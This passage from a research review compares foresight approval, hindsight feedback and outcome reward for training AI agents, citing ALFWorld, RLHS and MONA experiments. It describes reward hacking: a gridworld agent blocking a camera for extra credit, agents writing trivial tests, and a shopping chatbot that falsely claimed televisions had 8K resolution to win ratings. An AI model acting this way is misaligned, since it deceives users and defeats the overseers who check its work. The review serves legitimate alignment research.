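Opus 5.5's predictions grow by only 0.61 for each unit of actual change, from which Bansal and colleagues also conclude that every model underestimates large changes. But a good forecaster who is unsure should make cautious predictions. The same figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicts a change, the actual change averages about 80% of that size (0.49/0.61, where 0.49 is the square of the correlation), so by that measure its forecasts are slightly too large. Neither error affects the order of the ideas.

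AI has also overtaken experts at planning a series of experiments. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), 24 researchers and 20 models each directed the same coding assistant on machine-learning problems. Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempts with less than half the computing power. The experts were better at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation.

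Everyone in that test saw the score of each experiment before planning the next. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tried became roughly half as efficient. Four tasks are too few to be sure, but even a strong planner may depend on the fast, clean feedback that most open-ended work lacks.

In other fields, too, AI models have begun to predict some results better than human experts. One example is *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024). *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes work in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects in social-science experiments, often more reliably than human experts. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) found that people forecast better when they use such models as assistants.

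Expert misjudgment is becoming a less useful guide to how good raters are, because an AI rater may do better than the experts. But AI raters have done well in fields with many recorded results to learn from, and in those fields an agent could also most easily learn from outcomes directly. AI raters may therefore help least where developers most need a rater's approval.

### Training on predicted results

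Better predictions matter here only if they produce better agents. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* by training agents to solve machine-learning problems. Some agents received the real score of each solution. Others received a score predicted by a copy of the original, untrained model, which read the solution before anyone ran it. The figures are average percentiles on the leaderboards of past competitions, for agents with four and nine billion parameters.

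| Reward in training | Smaller agent | Larger agent |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 7.3 | 9.6 |
| Predicted results | 12.9 | 16.1 |
| Real results | 15.2 | 18.8 |
| Mostly predicted, about 10% real | 16.4 | 21.6 |

Predictions alone produced about 71% of the improvement that real results did, for both agents, and used less than a third of the computing power. The rater was no more capable than the agent it trained, which supports Lindner's view. But it scored complete solutions to well-defined problems, where the code shows most of what determines the result. A rater scoring the first week of a year-long project would have much less information.

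In this kind of training, each solution's score matters only in comparison with other attempts at the same problem. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) drop score prediction altogether in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*. Their model just picks the better of two programs. They prove that predicting both results first can't beat the best direct choice from the same information.

Order matters most, but correcting predicted scores can help even when their order stays the same. Yang and colleagues used the real results to correct the predicted scores in the mixed version. Their correction could never reverse the order of two solutions, but it improved the agents by 2.2 to 2.8 points compared with mixing the two kinds of reward uncorrected. The likely reason is that the distance between two scores determines how strongly training favors the better solution. A rater who exaggerates trivial differences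 will slow training even if every pair is in the right order.

### Explanations that mislead the rater

An explanation may be the most useful aid for a rater judging an unfamiliar idea, but it usually comes from the agent, which has an incentive to make its plan look good.

Experts can be swayed by presentation even when nobody is trying to fool them. Wen and colleagues selected pairs of ideas in which the more mathematically complex one had performed worse, and found that the complexity often misled the human experts but did not mislead their trained model.

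Some of the AI ideas that Si and colleagues tested also included plans that proved impractical. One relied on a dataset that didn't exist. Six proposed human evaluation, sometimes by native speakers of several languages, which the researchers who carried out the projects replaced with automatic evaluation to save time and money. A reviewer had praised one of these planned human evaluations as a potential major contribution. Leaving out all six ideas barely changes the results, so such plans explain only a small part of the overrating.

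Nobody had trained that AI to please these reviewers. Such training would increase the danger, because an agent that tries thousands of explanations will find and repeat the ones its rater scores highest. A second person or model could check the factual claims before the rater sees them. Discovering that a dataset doesn't exist takes a few minutes, though discovering that a plausible argument is wrong takes longer.

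Filan raised a related objection, which he attributed to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Suppose an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, and the rater approves it because they imagine the finished book selling well. They don't foresee that the book would be propaganda for AI. The rater has then rewarded the first step of a harmful plan, even though the AI was trained to optimize just one step ahead. Lindner agreed that such a plan could earn high approval, but he thought an agent was unlikely to learn it because the early steps would have to look better to the rater than ordinary good work.

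Filan concluded that a rater with partial knowledge could be the most dangerous. A rater who can't foresee that a strange corporate structure will be profitable has no reason to approve it. One who foresees both the profit and its shady source will reject it. A rater who foresees only the profit will approve it. Lindner thought this last case was rare, except where the forecast comes from something like a prediction market.

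### Where common sense is enough

Most of the evidence so far comes from judgments that are hard for anyone, such as which of two new research methods will work better, but much of what AI agents do is far more ordinary. A rater watching an agent book a restaurant table needs no special training to see that it should choose Friday rather than Thursday. People have practiced everyday tasks all their lives, mostly with prompt and accurate feedback. Kahneman and Klein point out that anyone can hear that a friend on the phone is tired.

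Strong Go moves are hard to judge partly because the alternatives are often nearly as good. In ordinary office work, the choice is often between options as different as answering a customer's question and ignoring it, and raters seldom rank such options in the wrong order. An agent could therefore learn a lot about office work from people who can't usefully judge Go moves.

Experts may also know which questions they can't answer. In *SciPredict* (2026), experts in the natural sciences predicted experimental results in their own areas and were right only about 20% of the time. But they were right on 80% of the questions they judged most feasible to predict and on 5% of those they judged least feasible. An AI developer could use ratings when the rater considers the question answerable, and wait for results otherwise. This would not have helped with the developers in METR's study, who saw no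 reason to doubt their estimates.

Raters' common sense is most useful while an agent still makes obvious mistakes. Once it stops making them, the remaining choices are between options that all look sensible, such as two competent marketing plans, one of which would earn 2% more. Raters have little practice at telling such options apart and rarely find out when they were wrong. This lack of feedback is a small obstacle for an agent that is still catching up with competent people and a much larger one for an agent that could surpass them.

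## Direct tests of foresight and hindsight feedback for AI agents

A developer could show raters what followed each action before asking for a score, so that they would find out when they were wrong. Scores given with this knowledge are *hindsight feedback*, and scores given before anyone knows what followed are *foresight feedback*. An experiment that trains the same agent on each kind can measure how much worse the agent performs when its raters have to predict. This difference only approximates the gap between foresight feedback and outcome-based training, because a rater with hindsight still gives an opinion about the results, while outcome-based training uses the measured results.

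### Scoring the steps to a hot mug

The most detailed comparison for agents uses ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores in which the agent types commands such as "go to" and "take". *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models on choosing the next action and on scoring actions from recorded runs. Many of the results concern JEV, a commercial model that answers a question with a choice or a score instead of text.

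In one recorded run, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug away cold, took it out again, heated it in the microwave and put it back. The researchers asked JEV whether each action had contributed usefully to the goal. They first showed JEV only the run up to that action, then added the simulator's immediate response, and later showed it the whole run.

| Action | In advance | With immediate response | With the whole run |
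|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Take the mug out again | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

In advance, JEV scored putting the cold mug away far above every step towards heating it. An agent that followed those scores would probably keep putting the mug away cold. The score for opening the microwave rose from 0.20 to 0.76 once JEV had the rest of the run, which included the heating. Even with hindsight, though, JEV scored putting the mug away cold, which the agent had to undo, above going to the microwave.

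Shah advised showing raters the immediate result of each action in computer tasks. Here that made the scores worse, because the simulator confirmed that the mug was in the cabinet, which raised JEV's confidence that putting it there had helped. Across 167 successful runs, showing JEV the immediate response moved an action by an average of 1.95 places in JEV's ranking of the run, and showing it the whole run moved an action by an average of 3.30 places. These figures measure how much the rankings changed, not whether they improved.

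JEV made this mistake despite having the relevant knowledge. Liu and colleagues collected 116 situations in which the agent stood at the destination holding an object that it still had to clean, heat or cool. When JEV had to choose the next action, it gave a 63.8% probability to putting the object down and only 14.6% to the steps that had to come first. When the researchers removed the destination from the goal, changing "put a heated mug on the side table" to "heat a mug", the probability of the necessary steps rose to 77.6%.

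A general reminder to consider dependencies between the requirements barely helped, changing the six models' success rates by −2.8 to +5.2 percentage points. Adding a worked example about a mug helped some models more. A person would be unlikely to make this mistake, but a rater who knows every relevant fact can still give a wrong score when one option seems to finish the job immediately.

### Adding the scores to outcome reward

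The researchers then used JEV's scores to train a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model attempted each task eight times, and the training signal for each action was

outcome advantage + 0.5 × (JEV's score − average score).

The outcome advantage is how much better that attempt turned out than the average attempt at the same task, in standard deviations. JEV assessed either whether each action had helped or how likely the agent was to complete the task after taking it. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a description.

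| Training signal | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Outcome plus foresight: will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Outcome plus foresight: did the action help? | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Outcome plus hindsight: will the task succeed? | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Outcome plus hindsight: did the action help? | 82.9% | 71.4% |

Once JEV has the whole run, asking it whether the task will succeed makes little sense, because the answer is the same for every action. When asked that question, JEV scored actions that completed part of a task only 0.05 higher than actions that changed nothing. When asked whether the action had helped, it scored them 0.36 higher. A developer who gives raters hindsight should therefore ask them whether each action helped.

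The best hindsight scores beat the foresight scores by about four or five points in both environments. The percentages imply that the ALFWorld test had 140 tasks, so the advantage there was about six tasks. The advantage was larger on tasks where one requirement had to be met before another, as with the mug. The agent completed 86.8% of these tasks with hindsight scores and 79.9% with foresight answers to the same question.

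The advantage over outcome reward alone is less certain. Liu and colleagues took the outcome-only results from an earlier paper. They tested each trained agent three times but do not report repeating the training. On WebShop, even the badly posed hindsight question came with an 11.5-point improvement, so some other difference between the two sets of training runs may have contributed.

The experiment also did not test approval alone, because every agent received outcome reward. If half the attempts at a task succeed, the outcome term separates an action in a successful attempt from one in a failed attempt by 2. The best hindsight scores separate a useful action from a useless one by only about 0.18 on average (half of 0.36). JEV's preference for putting cold mugs away therefore competed with a much stronger signal that those attempts failed. An agent trained only on the foresight scores would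 not have had the outcome reward to correct that preference.

JEV's scores probably mattered most when all eight attempts had the same result, because the outcome term is then zero and the scores are the only guidance.

JEV completed only 42.9% of the ALFWorld tasks when it chose the actions itself, while the agent it helped to train completed 82.9%. An agent trained on outcome reward alone completed 72.8%, so JEV's scores account for at most about ten of the 40 points. The 40-point gap is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for Lindner's view that judging is easier than doing. The researchers attribute JEV's usefulness largely to hindsight, which a rater in MONA would not have.

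Both environments also resemble board games more than office work. The simulator determines exactly whether the agent succeeded, and no task allows more than 30 actions. Liu and colleagues leave open whether their method would work for longer tasks such as software engineering.

### Shoppers who rate advice before and after buying

*RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing approval alone with results. It trained customer-advice chatbots on ratings given either right after the conversation or after a simulated purchase.

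Let *U* be the total value of what happens to the customer after the conversation. The paper distinguishes two estimates of it:

- The *foresight value* is the expected *U* according to what the customer believes after talking to the chatbot.
- The *hindsight value* is the expected *U* according to a separate model of the world, which predicts what the customer's choices will lead to.

A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the customer too optimistic, but this does not raise the hindsight value, because the world model's predictions do not depend on the chatbot's claims. This holds even if the world model is inaccurate, since the chatbot's claims do not cause its errors.

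The rater also has to see far enough ahead. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and later rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, *N* steps of hindsight give the difference in value between two chatbots to within

γᴺ⁺¹ / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, the largest possible total is 10. The possible error is 3.1 after ten steps of hindsight and 0.05 after 50. A rater who learns only the first consequences of some advice could therefore miss a large harm that develops slowly.

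In the main experiment, a customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, chose among three products. The chatbot had a table of each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. Buying nothing was worth 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement was worth −1. A suitable purchase was worth up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable product's. A larger language model played the customers and simulated the results.

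| Ratings used in training | Average rating (−1 to 1) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated purchase | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After a purchase simulated by the chatbot's own, smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate ratings earned almost perfect scores but left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. In one example, it claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly told the customer that none of them did.

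Liang and colleagues then tested a second pair of chatbots on 200 people. Right after the conversation, people rated the chatbot trained on immediate ratings 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained with hindsight 3.69. After buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second.

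If we treat the hindsight-trained chatbot as the outcome-trained one, the gap in the simulation is 0.18 − (−0.71) = 0.89, on a scale from −1 to 1. But these raters knew little beyond what the chatbot told them. A rater with the table of features could have rejected the claim about 8K resolution without predicting anything. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from information hidden from the raters, and a well-informed rater might have closed much of it without hindsight.

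### Does hindsight bring back longer hacks?

Farquhar and colleagues respond to this work in the MONA paper, where they classify flattery as a single-step hack because one response both deceives the rater and earns the reward. They are more concerned that hindsight feedback would bring back the incentive for multi-step hacks, as approval based on rollouts did in their loan task. They would keep foresight feedback and reduce flattery in other ways, such as giving raters better tools for detecting bad behavior.

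The two experiments are consistent with each other because their final scores differed in quality. In the simulated shop, a purchase scored well only if the product met the customer's requirement, so talking a customer into a bad purchase gained nothing. In the loan task, the final score rewarded using nationality, which the designers had forbidden.

Neither experiment shows what would happen in a long task with a mostly reliable result. The conversations with shoppers were short and gave the chatbot no way to interfere with a later check, so they are not evidence against the concern about longer hacks. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages.

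### Noisy approval and longer horizons

The MONA paper's Camera Dropbox gridworld, where an agent can block a camera to get credit for a second box, also shows what happens as approval gets less accurate. The grid has 16 squares, an episode lasts at most 50 steps, and each step subtracts 0.01 points.

Farquhar and colleagues calculated the value of each situation to an agent that behaves exactly as intended, then added a random error and used the result as approval. In the noisiest version they describe, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.9, nearly as large as the one point given for delivering a box. The errors were part of the approval function itself, so repeated training would not average them out.

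The researchers also varied the *optimization horizon*, the number of steps over which training adds up rewards. In their general formula, an agent with a horizon of *M* steps maximizes

the rewards from the next *M* steps + approval for where it then stands.

In the gridworld, they instead added approval to each step's reward. Training with a horizon of one step is MONA, and training with a horizon covering the whole episode is ordinary reinforcement learning.

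With perfect approval, the one-step agent delivered a single box as intended, and longer horizons made camera-blocking more common. With noisier approval, the one-step agent failed more often, and agents needed a longer horizon to do the job well. Even with a lot of noise, the researchers found a horizon at which the agent performed well without hacking.

Such a horizon can exist if, for example, delivering a box takes up to ten steps, while blocking the camera and delivering both boxes takes at least 16. An agent that looks 12 steps ahead can work out how to deliver a box without much help from the rater, but it can't see the reward for the second box when it decides whether to block the camera. With good approval from the rater, the agent can use a shorter horizon, which leaves more room for error in guessing how long the hack takes.

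Two variations fit this explanation. Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to deliver even one box, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval. So bad approval can be worse than none, at least for avoiding hacks. When the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera instead of one, longer horizons remained safe.

Developers of real agents may not be able to find a safe horizon. Farquhar and colleagues point out that developers won't know in advance how complex the hack is, so they have to estimate cautiously. Camera Dropbox was also designed so that the hack takes more steps than the honest task. In the paper's coding task, however, writing trivial tests takes no more steps than writing good ones, so no horizon would allow good work while excluding the hack.

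The simulated errors are also probably easier for the agent to overcome than a person's errors would be. Because they are independent, they may mislead the agent in one situation but not the next. A person who wrongly believes that boxes should never go near the left wall would undervalue a series of situations, and the agent might need a much longer horizon to see past them.

### A learned rater in the gridworld

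*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, published in March 2026, replaces the artificial approval with approval learned from examples. One simple classifier estimates the probability that an action is part of intended behavior, and another estimates the probability that it is part of a hack. The approval score is the first probability minus the second.

| Training | Intended behavior | Reward hacking |
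|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 99.9% | 0% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 11.9% | 0% |

The first two rows come from data that the MONA researchers released. The third comes from a new run of only 1,536 training steps, enough for about 31 full-length episodes. The original work used about a million steps.

The agent with learned approval showed intended behavior slightly more often than the one with ordinary training, by about 4 percentage points. But it avoided hacking mostly by accomplishing very little. Its average true return was −0.363, and an agent that wandered for all 50 steps without delivering a box would get −0.5. The paper cautions that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

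A longer run might produce a competent agent, or one that has learned to exploit the classifiers' mistakes. The classifiers also learned from labeled examples of hacking. MONA is supposed to work even when the rater has never thought of the hack. That case matters most to MONA's designers, and this test doesn't cover it.

### Step scores without final results

*ScalePRM* (2025) reports that a model trained only on scores for its reasoning steps, without access to the correct answers, averaged 41.13% on three sets of math problems. A model trained on whether its final answer was correct scored 38%.

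*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a less encouraging result. One of its two step-scoring models led to reward hacking in every model the researchers trained with it. The other led to a milder hack in a seven-billion-parameter model, which learned to write a single correct step and stop, so it never solved the problem. Rewarding correct final answers on 10% of the data did not reliably improve performance or delay the hacking.

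The quality of the scores probably explains part of the difference. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model had to make a decision and cite the features that justified it, and a program could check the reasons exactly. Training on the program's scores raised the true score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. With training only on the decision, the true score ended at 0.714, because the model soon got nearly every decision right and 137 of the 150 training steps taught it nothing. The gap in this experiment is therefore negative, but no human rater could check reasons as exactly as the program did.

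Researchers who train agents on step scores seldom withhold the results:

- *FaithMed* (2026) added step scores to outcome reward in medical reasoning and obtained larger gains than from outcome reward alone.
- *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) added an AI judge's opinion of the model's reasoning on long documents, and the average score fell from 57.58 to 56.29.
- *SeekJudge* (2026) trained agents to operate ordinary computer programs. Its AI judge's scores worked at least as well as rule-based checks of the result, but the judge examined long recorded runs, so this is mainly a success for hindsight.
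- *ABSeeker* (2026) replaced the usual score for the whole run with step scores for search agents, but calculated them by working backward from the correct answer.

The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes several other new methods that score steps after the run is complete. Developers of agents for long tasks score steps this way because, as *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes, they want more detailed feedback without paying people to label every step. They have little reason to hide the results from the judge unless they are worried about multi-step hacking.

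### The missing comparison

As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to have trained the same agent once on foresight approval alone and once on outcomes alone in long, realistic tasks. Yang and colleagues came close by training agents on predicted scores, but their rater judged complete solutions instead of early steps. In the MONA paper's coding and loan tasks, neither agent learned from approval alone.

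Removing the outcome term from Liu and colleagues' formula while keeping the foresight scores would fill part of this gap. Each action's credit would then depend only on its own approval, which is very close to MONA. JEV's queries cost only $22 to $30 per training run. The experiment would show how large the approval shortfall is in short tasks with a reliable measure of success, but not how large an outcome shortfall a bad proxy causes.

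To compare foresight and hindsight feedback, researchers would need a task with an imperfect reward and a better measure kept out of training. For example, they could train one coding agent on whether its finished code passes tests, and another on engineers' approval of each step before anyone runs the code. Project maintainers who had no part in the training could then judge both agents' work.

The comparison should use complete tasks. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that agents trained over many steps improve mainly at carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors, not at choosing consistently better single steps. Comparing the two agents one action at a time could therefore miss most of what outcome-based training taught.

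The agent experiments described here also lacked human training scores. Models or formulas supplied all the scores, though people tested the shopping chatbots. This is understandable, because human rating would take so long. Each training run with JEV involved 19,200 attempts, and an ALFWorld attempt could include 30 actions. A person who spent one minute on each action could need up to 9,600 hours, or almost five years of full-time work. Researchers would have to collect ratings for a sample of actions and train a model to predict the rest, so the experiment would measure that model's mistakes along with the experts'.
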